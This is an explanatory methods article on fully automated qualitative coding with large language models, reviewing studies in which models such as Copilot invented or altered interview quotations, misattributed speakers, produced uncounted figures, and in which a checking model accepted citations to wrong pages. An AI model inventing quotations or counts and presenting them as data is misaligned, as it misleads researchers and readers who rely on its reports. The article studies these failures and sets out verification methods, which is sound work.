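# Fully automated qualitative coding with large language models: fabrication, bias and opacity

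## What qualitative coding is and what happens when a model does it alone

Qualitative coding means attaching short labels, called codes, to passages of text to record what they are about or what they mean. Researchers code interviews, focus groups and open survey answers so that they can compare, count or write about what people said. The work is slow because somebody has to read everything, often more than once. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers, companies and public bodies have begun to use large language models for this work. These are programs that learn from huge collections of text and generate new text in response to written instructions. Often a person then checks the output against the interviews. In fully automated coding, the model's output goes into the findings without this check.

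### One passage, coded by hand

Suppose a diabetes clinic wants to know why patients miss appointments, and one patient gives an interviewer this (invented) answer:

> "It's two buses, and if the first one's late I've lost the morning. My manager says fine, go, but then I'm the one staying late on Friday. The nurse is lovely, I'll give her that. Last time I just rang the clinic and said I had a cold."

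The clinic's researchers have a codebook, a list of codes with definitions, rules for use and examples. It has three codes. *Transport* covers trouble getting to the clinic, such as "there's nowhere to park". *Work* covers clashes between an appointment and a paid job, such as "I'd lose a shift". *Staff* covers complaints about how clinic employees treat patients, such as "they talk over me", and a rule excludes praise. Applying a codebook fixed in advance is called deductive coding. In inductive coding, the researcher starts without a list and develops the codes while reading the text. In *Comparing the Efficacy and Efficiency of Human and Generative AI*, Prescott and colleagues (2024) call deductive coding "top-down" and inductive coding "bottom-up".

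| What the patient says | Deductive code | Inductive code |
|---|---|---|
| Two buses, a lost morning | Transport | A late bus costs half a day |
| Manager agrees, then a late Friday | Work | Permission that has to be repaid |
| The nurse is lovely | None (praise does not count) | Warmth toward the nurse |
| Said I had a cold | None (no code fits) | Giving the clinic an acceptable excuse |

Even here the coder has to use judgement. Read alone, "My manager says fine, go" suggests there is no clash, but the rest of the sentence shows that there is one. The invented cold fits none of the three deductive codes, though it may be the most useful detail in the passage for a clinic that records patients' stated reasons.

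Thematic analysis then groups codes into themes, which are patterns of meaning that run across a set of texts. If a second patient swaps shifts to attend and a third pays a neighbour to mind her children, an analyst might write a theme such as "to keep appointments, patients make sacrifices that clinic staff never see". The analyst would support it by quoting the first patient, "then I'm the one staying late on Friday", so that readers can judge whether the theme fits what the patient said.

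### What an error means

In many projects the codes end up as numbers. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, treat coding of this sort as measurement and the model as an imperfect instrument. They warn that wrong labels can bias regression coefficients and distort p-values even when accuracy looks high. Simple arithmetic shows how. If *p* is the true share of patients who describe a clash with work, *s* the share of those patients whom the coder catches, and *f* the share of all other patients to whom the coder wrongly gives the code, then

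observed share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If a code truly applies to 10% of patients, and a coder catches 90% of those cases but also wrongly flags 10% of the other patients, the observed share is 9% plus 9%, or 18%. The coder is right about nine patients in ten, yet the observed share is nearly double the true one. With the same error rates in two groups, true shares of 10% and 20% come out as 18% and 26%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to eight. If the error rates differ between the groups (systematic error), the coding can produce a gap where none exists.

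This arithmetic does not apply to reflexive thematic analysis, in which the researcher's own interpretation is the instrument and agreement between coders is not the goal. One analyst may label the Friday sentence "permission that has to be repaid" and another "goodwill with a limit". Neither has made a mistake, and there is no true share to estimate. An error here is a reading that the passage does not support, or a theme that nobody reached by thinking about the interviews. Researchers disagree about whether a model can take part at all. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (2025) was signed by 419 researchers, while Greenhalgh (2026) argues against a blanket refusal in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*.

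### The steps of an automated run

*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which researchers read the material themselves before using the model, then check its work after it produces codes, after it produces themes and again at the end. A fully automated run follows the same steps without the researchers' reading or checks. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4 received the interview excerpt "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine" and returned two codes, one for recognising false empathy and one for observing inauthentic behaviour in a manager. The researchers reviewed every code, merged duplicates, reworded vague labels and discarded codes that oversimplified what people had said.

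Qualitative coding starts with transcription, and sometimes translation. Software that transcribes "can't" as "can" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and a literal translation can lose the sharp tone of "says fine, go". These mistakes carry through to every later step. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues, 2026), a review of 42 studies, cites one in which the output of a locally run Mistral-7B model was highly sensitive to translation.

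Next the analyst uploads the text, whole or in pieces. Uploading whole transcripts is risky because quality can fall with length. In one study from the same review, ChatGPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview became less accurate and less complete as documents grew longer. The concern remains with newer models. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study of people's views of robots and software agents, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 over material from 31 participants in four batches to avoid degraded output. But splitting the text can remove context. If a piece ends at "My manager says fine, go", the model is likely to return a code for a supportive employer.

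The next step is the prompt, the written instruction to the model. Ornelas and colleagues use a coding prompt with five parts: the research context, the type of data, the task, the criteria for a good code, and the output format, which is a table with columns for the quotation, the code and its justification. A prompt can fail by being vague or by suggesting the answer. If it leaves out the clinic's rule about praise, for example, the model may well code the sentence about the nurse as *Staff*.

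The model now generates codes by computing how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. Fang and colleagues point out that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label. The model may miss a passage that deserved a code, or it may attach an unsupported code, where the passage is real but does not justify the code. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues found that over-application of codebook categories was common in deductive coding.

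The next step is to merge the codes into themes. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 run, the researchers pooled the codes from all four batches into one codebook, and the model built its themes from that. *Auto-TA* (2025) describes a system in which four copies of GPT-4o, each with an assigned role, code the full transcript. Further copies then turn the codes into themes "without human review", and another automated component acts as critic. In both systems, codes that differ in meaning can end up under one heading. For example, "a late bus costs half a day" and "permission that has to be repaid" might both go under "logistical barriers", which would leave the manager out of the findings.

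The model then supplies quotations for each theme. Unless separate software copies them from the transcript, the model generates them the same way it generates labels, so it can fabricate them. For example, it might produce "My manager makes me pay for every appointment", which fits the clinic's theme but which the patient never said. Genuine quotations can also mislead when they come from the participant who put the point most strongly.

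The last step is writing the report. The most common failure here is claiming more than the codes support, such as writing "most patients" without having counted them or applying a theory that the data do not justify. In the review by Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues, three of the four studies that examined theme development reported that theory was forced onto the data or misapplied.

### How common it is, and which tools offer it

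Published studies give only a rough, partial idea of adoption. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed health research from 2022 onward, finishing in December 2025. Of the 42 studies that qualified, 12 dated from 2024 and 30 from 2025. ChatGPT accounted for nearly two-thirds of the models in them. The review included only studies that reported something about how well the AI performed, so it leaves out routine use. It also leaves out companies' internal work. The amount of material available for coding is large. *Position* (2025), a paper on clinical transcripts, puts the number of healthcare interviews that undergo thematic analysis in the United States alone at more than 900,000 a year.

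Tools for automated coding are easy to get. NVivo, MAXQDA and ATLAS.ti, which *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) lists as widely used for organising coded data, now have AI features. According to Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues, researchers use these packages and general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to transcribe recordings, code transcripts automatically and produce summary themes. Some research groups build their own systems. *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) presents one that revises its codebook over repeated passes and tracks the provenance of its results, because earlier systems were criticised for leaving no audit trail.

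The largest case so far comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In one week of December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that asks a set list of questions and adapts the follow-ups. 80,508 people took part, across 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports that classifiers running on Claude gave each conversation one main hope and as many concerns as applied, and also coded the person's occupation and overall sentiment. Most of the findings are percentages. For example, 18.8% of respondents wanted "professional excellence" above all, and 26.7% worried that AI is unreliable. The company also used Claude to pull out representative quotations. A small team of researchers analysed the de-identified responses, and the quotations chosen for publication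 went through a further manual review to remove identifying details.

A month later, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews. Claude inferred from each conversation whether the person's job was under threat from AI, and the researchers compared the results with the share of each occupation's tasks for which people use Claude. For every ten-point rise in that share, perceived job threat rose by 1.3 points. The interviewer had not asked directly about many of the variables Claude inferred, and the company acknowledges that its inferences "could be wrong". Small differences in error between occupations could distort a slope this small. If the classifier detected job threat more readily in the way software engineers talk than in the way teachers do, the slope would be steeper even if the two groups were equally worried.

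### The time it saves

There are still good reasons to automate coding. At ten minutes an interview, one reader would need about 13,400 hours, or more than seven working years, to read Anthropic's interviews once. Fang and colleagues note that hand coding is also inconsistent from one coder to the next. Prescott and colleagues argue that findings in health research lose relevance when they arrive after the policy or the patients' needs have changed.

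In their review, Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues report analyses up to 97% faster than human-led ones. That figure comes from a single 2024 study, in which Prescott and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. The other savings in the review, all from 2024 and 2025 studies, are similar or smaller. ChatGPT-4 cut the time for coding maternity-care interviews by 81%. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 analyzed interviews from a community eye clinic about 20 times faster than people did. Llama 3 70B took eight days to analyze 38 interviews about suicides, which had taken human analysts four months. A grounded theory analysis, which builds a theory up from the codes, took about a day with ChatGPT-4 Turbo and three weeks by hand. These are old models, and a current one would hardly be the slow part of any such project.

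The slow part of automated coding is the work around the model. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues found that preparing the data, verifying the output and correcting it reduce the time saved. Skipping verification avoids some of that work, which is part of why it is tempting. In the study of Mistral-7B, checking the output increased the researchers' workload. Fang and colleagues also count the hours spent training staff, writing prompts and running trials, and conclude that coding by hand can still be cheaper for smaller projects.

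## Invented and altered quotations: how often they occur and how to find them

A large language model may invent or alter the quotations in an automated analysis. This matters because readers tend to trust quotations, which look like raw data, more than anything else in a qualitative report. Quotations are also the easiest part to check. People can argue about whether a code fits a passage, but whether a participant said a sentence is a matter of fact, and a computer can search the transcript for it in a fraction of a second.

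### Five faults

Researchers often use "hallucination" for any false output that a language model presents as fact. For quotations, it is better to separate five faults, because each needs a different check. The examples below continue the case of the fictional diabetes clinic.

| Fault | Example from the clinic | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | "I've stopped asking for time off", which no patient said | Searching the transcripts for the exact words |
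| Altered quotation | "If the first one's late I've lost the day" (the patient said "the morning") | The same search, then a search for near matches |
| Wrong speaker | The interviewer's "So work makes it hard?" printed as a patient's words | Looking up who spoke |
| Real quotation under an unsupported code | "Said I had a cold" coded as *Illness*, though the patient was making an excuse | A person reading the passage |
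| Invented count | "14 of 20 patients described a clash with work", when nobody counted | Counting the coded passages |

The line between invented and altered quotations is not always clear. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), 68 of the excerpts from one model set-up (27%) were summaries, and two more contained only the interviewer's speech. A summary inside quotation marks contains words nobody said, and could count as either a fabrication or a drastic alteration.

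Unsupported codes are harder to spot because the quoted words are real. In *Multimorbidity and AI-enabled health and social care*, a participant said of something in the past that "you can only move forward, can't you?" The model labelled this "quiet resignation". The researchers checked the wider transcript, decided the label overstated the emotion, and dropped it. The unsupported part can also be a single word. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, a disabled student worried that robots might have picked up "sexism, racism, and ableism". Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded this as concern about "AI bias and discrimination". The student had not used the word "discrimination", and the code left out ableism, which the human analyst put first.

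### Why a model produces them

A language model generates a quotation the way it generates a code, one probable word or word fragment at a time, rather than cutting and pasting it from the transcript. When the transcript is part of the input, the next word of the real sentence usually has by far the highest probability, so most quotations are accurate. But no step in this process compares the finished sentence with the transcript.

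The longer a quotation is, the more likely a model is to alter it. If a model copied each word correctly 99.5% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would reproduce a ten-word quotation exactly 95% of the time and a thirty-word quotation 86% of the time. In practice, errors probably cluster where people repeat themselves, break off or say "uh", because a model is often more likely to generate a tidier version than the exact words.

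A model can also invent quotations when it is working normally. Suppose it has just generated the theme "Employers make patients pay for appointments" and an opening quotation mark. A sentence that a patient might plausibly say is then a probable continuation, whether or not a patient said it. The model can generate a source for the sentence in the same way, so a precise reference is no evidence that the quotation is real. *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis* reports that a model asked for direct quotations from an interview file returned invented ones, complete with page and line numbers.

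The other three faults have similar origins. A speaker's name may appear several lines above their words, and an interviewer's remark about work fits a theme about work as well as a patient's does. A passage containing "I had a cold" resembles many passages about illness, which makes *Illness* a probable code. A phrase like "14 of 20 patients" is natural in a findings section, so the model can generate it without counting anything, unless it first lists the cases or runs a program that counts them. On small, well-defined tasks, the counts can be nearly right. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), which used 23 interview transcripts about data curation, the model's count of mentions matched the original codebook in 83–87% of transcripts and was off by one in the rest.

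Long inputs make these errors more likely. The model has more passages to confuse with the right one, and some chat products may pass it only part of an uploaded file, so it cannot copy from the rest. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, ran Mistral 7B on Danish interviews about family life and noticed that its output became less stable as segments grew longer. They settled on giving it two question-and-answer pairs at a time. When the model grouped codes into themes, they used batches of 12 because other batch sizes led it to hallucinate about what the codes contained. These observations come from early trials of a small model, and the researchers did not test segment length systematically.

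Requiring a fixed number of quotations may also lead a model to invent or alter them. If the prompt demands two quotations per theme and the interviews contain only one, the model still has to supply a second. Loosely worded prompts can also cause problems. For *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, researchers first asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for "2 key quotes or phrases" per theme. This allowed paraphrases that they could not verify, so they changed the prompt to require verbatim quotations. None of these studies varied only the number of quotations, so the effect of a quota is a reasonable inference that they did not measure.

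### Copilot in September 2024

The worst figures come from Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*. They searched for health research from before 2022 with a published thematic analysis and published data, and found five studies. The topics were adolescent health workers in India during the pandemic, food labelling disputes at the World Trade Organization, parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, health governance after Brexit, and older employees in health care.

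In September 2024 the team uploaded each dataset to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. In a single prompt, they told it to read and code the data, build four to eight themes, validate them and document the process. They also told it to state how many participants supported each theme and to supply quotations, all within 800 words. Each output took between 61 and 123 seconds. The team ran the prompt three times per dataset and appraised the first output. They searched the data for each whole quotation, then for three-word runs and key words from it, and called it fabricated only if they found nothing similar.

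On average, Copilot fabricated 57.5% of the quotations in an output, modified 6.5% and reproduced 36.0% correctly. One quotation it invented for the Brexit dataset begins "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue, especially for Scotland", which sounds more like a report than a person talking. Copilot took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some datasets had more than 150. It never gave the number of participants behind each theme.

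The standard deviation of the fabrication rate was 44.5 percentage points, which is enormous for a percentage. It means that the five outputs had little in common. The published means, standard deviations and numbers of quotations fit together if Copilot fabricated 0 of 14 quotations in one output, 2 of 10 in another, and 8 of 10, 7 of 8 and 16 of 16 in the rest. That makes 33 of 58 overall, or 57%. So the average does not describe a typical output. Three were almost worthless as evidence, one needed repairs and one was clean. (Anyone citing the paper should take the rate from its table of quotation accuracy. A sentence in the results gives 44.5% as the share fabricated, but that is the standard deviation.)

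Jowsey and colleagues applied the same test to the published human analyses, and on average could not find 14.8% of those quotations in the data (standard deviation 20.5). They discuss this as possible fabrication by humans, but the evidence for that is weak. For the study on older employees, the research team interviewed 54 people but deposited only 15 transcripts, so the missing quotations may well come from the other 39 interviews. The missing quotations in the study of Indian health workers are harder to explain, because its full dataset was available. Jowsey and colleagues wrote to both research teams and got no reply. They also found that the human researchers had altered 6.2% of their quotations, almost the same share as Copilot. In one case, the published version of a health worker's advice on COVID-19 includes "cleaning used masks", which is not in the transcript passage. On this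 evidence, Copilot differed from the human researchers in inventing quotations.

In November 2025, *Correction* (2025) by Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues replaced two supplementary tables and a supplementary figure, including the list of reported quotations. The notice does not explain what was wrong with the old versions, and the percentages in the article itself are unchanged.

### The same interviews, one at a time

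De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blames the invented and altered quotations on the design of the experiment, arguing that uploading more than twenty interviews at once overloaded Copilot. De Paoli, who also disputes the open letter against generative AI in reflexive research, retested one of the five datasets, the interviews about parents with borderline personality traits. Copilot had fabricated seven of eight quotations for this dataset and modified the eighth. In December 2025, he ran the interviews through GPT-4o one at a time, with a short prompt for coding and separate prompts for the later steps. This produced 273 codes, each with a quotation.

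De Paoli writes that this process "produces quotes that are all in the data", but he checked only 21 of the 273 quotations and does not explain how he chose them. He traced all 21 to the interviews, though four had words missing. If the 21 were a random sample, finding no fabrications among them would still be compatible with about 35 among the 273, or 13%. He also matched 20 of the model's quotations to ones in the published article, which is further evidence that many are real.

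He describes the four shortened quotations as ellipsis, the normal practice of leaving words out, but one example he prints is more troubling because the practitioner never spoke the quoted sentence. The practitioner said that there was never any childcare "or school holidays or whatever", called this "a basic", and then spoke of what "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o joined the two ends into "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", without dots to mark the cut. This roughly keeps the practitioner's point. In another example, the model dropped the opening "I feel on one hand" and started with a capital letter, as if the speaker had begun there. Four in 21 is 19%, a much higher rate of alteration than the 6.5% in the Copilot outputs.

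The rerun is still strong evidence that Copilot's result was avoidable. An analyst can go back to the interview to repair a shortened quotation, but not an invented one.

### One focus group, three tools

Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, audited every quotation from a smaller coding task. The data was a 12,172-word transcript of one focus group from July 2025, in which two facilitators and seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool for physical activity. In October 2025 the team gave the transcript to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set of prompts that turns ChatGPT into a coding tool. The models and two human analysts independently coded the transcript with a fixed codebook and then developed codes of their own. The models agreed with an expert panel's reference coding about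 as often as the human analysts did.

The coding rules required a verbatim quotation and a segment number for every code and excluded anything the facilitators said. For the codes the models had developed themselves, a researcher compared each quotation with the transcript and judged whether it supported the code.

| Result of the check | ChatGPT-5 | QualiGPT | Claude 4 Sonnet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
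| Full match | 31 | 45 | 71 | 147 |
| Partial match | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| No match | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Facilitator's words coded | 1 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Segments coded | 34 | 55 | 79 | 168 |

Hill and colleagues derive three error rates from these counts. The strict rate includes only the 2 of 168 segments with no match. Counting the facilitators' words as errors too brings the total to 16, and adding the partial matches brings it to 21.

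| Error rate | Errors among 168 segments | Pooled rate | Average of the three tools, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| With facilitator speech | 16 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| With partial matches as well | 21 | 12.5% | 12.4% |

The pooled rate counts every segment equally, while the published rate averages the three tools' percentages and so counts every tool equally. ChatGPT-5 coded only 34 segments and rarely used the facilitators' words, but its low rate has the same weight in the average as Claude 4 Sonnet's rate over 79 segments. Averaging therefore lowers the middle figure from 9.5% to 8.6%. Both methods are valid, since the pooled rate describes the segments in this study and the average gives the expected rate for a tool picked at random from the three.

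The categories do not correspond exactly to the five faults. "No match" includes real passages that fail to support their code, so the two errors in that category may not be fabrications. According to Hill and colleagues, partial matches usually reflect a borderline interpretation. The most common error by far was the wrong speaker, although the transcript clearly labelled the facilitators' segments.

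ChatGPT-5's record of 0 false quotations in 34 also cannot rule out a true error rate as high as 8.4%, by the usual 95% standard. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in 34 is (1 − *p*)³⁴, which is 5% when *p* is 8.4%. A common shortcut, three divided by the number checked, gives 3/34, or about 9%. For Claude 4 Sonnet's 0 in 79, the limit is just under 4%. These limits are too low, because errors are not independent. One Copilot output contained 14 genuine quotations and no false ones, and another contained 16 false ones and no genuine ones.

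### What lies between 57.5% and 1.2%

The definitions do not explain the difference. Hill and colleagues' strict category is wider than Jowsey and colleagues' "fabricated" because it includes unsupported codes, so the focus group rate would be 1.2% or lower under the narrower definition.

The two tasks were very different, however. Copilot received whole datasets and had to produce a finished report in 800 words. Hill and colleagues' models received one transcript of moderate length and had to return a list, with a segment number tying each quotation to its place in the text. De Paoli's rerun used the same interviews as Jowsey and colleagues and found no fabrications in his sample, which suggests that the set-up matters a great deal. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, before the Copilot test, so the improvement did not require a newer generation of models. But he changed the prompt, the amount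 of text and the software all at once, and Jowsey and colleagues do not name the model that Copilot was using, so his result cannot show which change mattered most.

Temperature, the setting that controls how often a model selects less probable words, is unlikely to be the main reason. De Paoli used zero, the most predictable setting, and Hill and colleagues used the default of 1.0, yet both found few or no invented quotations.

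Luck may also explain some of the gap, since Hill and colleagues had only one transcript and Copilot also did perfectly on one dataset out of five. The most likely explanation is that the set-up made most of the difference and the model and the material added to it. Someone who uploads a folder of interviews to a chatbot and asks for a report is working much more like Jowsey and colleagues than like Hill and colleagues, even if the chatbot is far better than Copilot was in 2024.

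### Newer models

Newer models do not always quote more faithfully. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a study of software that drafts individual education plans, had several models extract parents' concerns from the same ten interviews. The researchers told the models to use the parents' own words, then checked by program whether each quotation appeared in the transcript. The share of quotations that were verbatim was 95.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 94.4% for Llama-4-Maverick, 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 40.6% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview.

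Ignoring punctuation raised both of the low figures to 59.4%. The remaining quotations may include light paraphrases as well as inventions, since both fail the test. But readers expect quotation marks to contain the parent's exact words, and models from two leading companies often did not reproduce them. Fine-tuning a small model, Breeze-7B, on examples with verbatim quotations raised its rate from 25.0% to 81.0%.

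The best result so far for a model released in 2026 comes from *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), which used strict instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 judged what interview transcripts revealed about 46 participants' answers to 17 questions, making 782 judgements in each of two audits. The protocol required a verbatim quotation for every claim about a transcript. A program checked the quotations and found no violations in either audit. However, searching for evidence on set questions is easier than building themes.

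*Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (Beck, Cucinella and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary qualitative work. The researchers recorded a workshop at which five groups, each including one stroke patient, designed aids for daily life. They gave Copilot, by then running GPT-5.5, one group's transcript at a time and asked it to list the ten most important design considerations and up to five that the patient had raised, each with a verbatim quotation. They report verifying all the quotations against the transcripts but do not say how many errors, if any, they found and corrected.

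Their appendix shows why matching the words is not enough. At least two of the 25 quotations listed under the patients' own considerations seem to come from somebody else. One, from the group that designed a shower aid, contains "he has to think about that so much". Another, from the group working on pill packs, begins "he also suggests securing a box". In both, somebody else is talking about the patient, although the second reports the patient's idea. The recordings were in Spanish, and the team translated them by machine before Copilot processed them, so "verbatim" here means faithful to the English translation. A Spanish speaker had checked the translation for one of the five groups.

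### Checking every quotation

Software can check the exact wording of every quotation, so there is no reason to check only a sample. The analyst needs the transcripts as the model received them, with each turn numbered and its speaker named, and a table that lists each of the model's quotations with the turn it supposedly comes from. If the text is a translation or an automatic transcription, the recording remains the final authority.

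The program should first search for an exact match, ignoring differences that do not change the words, such as line breaks, double spaces, curly or straight quotation marks and formatting symbols. The study of parent-teacher interviews, for example, removed all spaces and converted equivalent characters to one standard form before searching. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the program should search for each part separately and check that the parts appear in the right order within the same turn.

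Skipping this preparation produces many false alarms. In *TenetBench* (2026), a language model judged other models' answers in Russian and cited a fragment of the answer for each violation it reported. Of 1,343 fragments, 837 (62.3%) matched the answer character for character. Another 288 matched once the researchers ignored formatting symbols, 133 were shortened or rearranged, and 85 (6.3%) did not occur in the answer.

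*Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sadki, 2026) describes the same problem at a foundation that trains health workers. In July 2026, the foundation's software blocked two finished reports because 17 quotations did not match the course records. Fourteen were verbatim, but the program failed to match them because of details such as doubled quotation marks in the exported files and emphasis marks that a participant had typed. The drafting model had altered the other three, for instance by smoothing a phrase. The diagnosis took an hour, and the staff then restored the original wording.

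Quotations that fail the exact search go to a fuzzy search, which finds the most similar stretch of text and scores the similarity. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) contains a short Python example that scores similarity from 0 to 1, labels 0.8 or more "exact" and 0.5 or more "partial", and treats anything lower as a misquotation. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both texts, so a short quotation compared with a long passage scores low even when every word is right. For example, a genuine 100-character quotation inside a 1,000-character passage gets about 0.18. Anyone adapting this method should have the program compare the quotation with stretches of roughly its own length.

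The other problem is the label "exact", because a quotation can score high even when its meaning is reversed. "I can take the morning off" scores 0.96 against "I can't take the morning off". A high score alone should never be enough to accept a quotation. A person should compare the two versions side by side, with the differences marked. If the fuzzy search finds nothing, it is worth searching for a few distinctive words, as Jowsey and colleagues did, before calling the quotation fabricated.

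Searching by meaning cannot replace searching for the exact words, because a good paraphrase would also pass. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026) used software that compares meanings to look for evidence behind a model's statements. This method can show that a theme has some basis in an interview, but it cannot establish that anyone said the quoted words.

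Once the program has found a quotation, it can compare the speaker's name in the transcript with the name in the report. Short remarks such as "yes, exactly" may occur many times, so the program needs the turn number to find the right one. Comparing names would by itself have caught 14 of the 21 errors in Hill and colleagues' audit. Deleting the interviewer's words beforehand would also prevent them, but an answer like "not really" is hard to interpret without the question. The source needs checking even when the words are right. *mimeo* (2026) tests a system that compiles experts' public statements. With the system's quotation filter off, 2 of 36 quotations were invented and attributed to living people. With the filter on, all 34 quotations had a match, but one was attributed to the wrong source.

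A person then has to read each quotation in context and decide whether it supports the code, which a string search cannot do. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines medical claims that models backed with quotations. Among claims whose quotations passed a verbatim check, 36.2% were strictly supported for GPT-4.1-mini, 62.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and 79.0% for GPT-5-mini. Under a lenient standard, the figures were between 87.4% and 99.8%. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made these judgements, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. GPT-5.4-mini's strict rate fell from 77.2% for claims under 25 words to 51.5% for those of 35 words or more, which is a reason to be wary of long theme statements that rest on one quotation.

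Relying on a second model for the whole check is risky because it can accept a quotation that does not appear on the cited page. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) replaced correct page numbers in legal citations with wrong ones and asked GPT-5 whether the cited page supported the text. In one case, the quoted words concerned how courts should read statements in context, while the cited page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, although an ordinary text search would have shown that the quoted words were not on the page.

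Counts need a separate check. A program should count how many different participants have each code in the table of codes, and the report's figures should come from that count, never from the model's prose. The count is only as accurate as the codes, but other people can at least reproduce it.

A better design is to have the model return only the number of the relevant turn and have software insert the words from the transcript. This makes fabricated and altered wording impossible, although the model can still choose the wrong turn or attach an unsupported code. Jeldtoft and Yousef follow a similar principle by having the program, rather than the model, keep the link between each code and its segment.

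Before replacing a false quotation with a real one, the analyst should check whether the theme has any other support. The model may have invented the quotation because the interviews contained no evidence for the theme.

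## Wrong and missed codes: what agreement with human coders does and does not show

Even if every quotation is genuine, some codes may be wrong or missing. Researchers look for these errors by having people code the same text and counting how often the model agrees with them. The result depends heavily on how they count agreement. A model can agree with experts on more than nine decisions in ten and still miss most of the passages the experts coded.

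### One comparison, seven scores

In October 2025, Hill and colleagues, whose audit found few false quotations, also tested how well the same tools applied a fixed codebook of ten codes, such as "privacy and data concerns" and "patient expertise". Each coder made 1,240 yes-or-no decisions, one for each code in each of 124 segments of participants' speech. A panel of three researchers supplied the expert reference codes.

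On average, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT agreed with the panel on 93.5% of the decisions. But their average sensitivity, the share of the panel's codes that they also assigned, was only 0.30. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged 0.34. The following counts are consistent with the published scores for ChatGPT-5 and show how agreement can be much higher than sensitivity and kappa.

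| | Panel: yes | Panel: no |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5: yes | *a* = 21 | *b* = 24 |
| ChatGPT-5: no | *c* = 57 | *d* = 1,138 |

In the next table, *N* is the total of 1,240, *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. The last column gives the scores of an imaginary coder who assigns no codes.

| Measure | Formula | ChatGPT-5 | No codes at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement (*A*) | (*a* + *d*) / *N* | 93.5% | 93.7% |
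| Sensitivity, also called recall | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 0.27 | 0 |
| Specificity | *d* / (*b* + *d*) | 0.98 | 1 |
| Precision | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 0.47 | undefined |
| F1 | 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) | 0.34 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), where *E* = [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) + (*c* + *d*)(*b* + *d*)] / *N*² | 0.31 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), where *E* = 2*q*(1 − *q*) and *q* = (2*a* + *b* + *c*) / 2*N* | 0.93 | 0.93 |

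The imaginary coder beats ChatGPT-5 on percentage agreement, because the panel answered no to nearly everything. (Hill and colleagues put the average prevalence of the codes at 7.8%, which would give the imaginary coder 92.2%. The scores of all five coders fit a prevalence of about 6.3% better. That is 7.8 segments per code, so the published percentage may really be a count.)

Precision is the share of the model's codes that the panel also assigned, and F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Both measures leave out the 1,138 decisions where neither the model nor the panel assigned the code, so they are more informative when codes are rare.

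Kappa and AC1 use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa's estimate is how often two coders would agree if each answered at random while keeping their own rate of yes answers. ChatGPT-5 answered yes 3.6% of the time and the panel 6.3%, so random answers would agree on 90.5% of decisions. Actual agreement was 2.9 points higher, out of a possible 9.5, which gives a kappa of 0.31. AC1 assumes far less chance agreement when a code is rare, here 9.4%, so it stays close to the raw percentage agreement.

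Hill and colleagues used AC1 for their main test of whether each tool was non-inferior to the human analysts, meaning no more than 0.03 worse. All three tools passed, and ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet were statistically superior. But the human analysts' average AC1 was 0.92, and a coder who applied no codes would score 0.92 or 0.93, depending on which prevalence is right. Such a coder would probably pass the test, so passing it is weak evidence that a tool can code.

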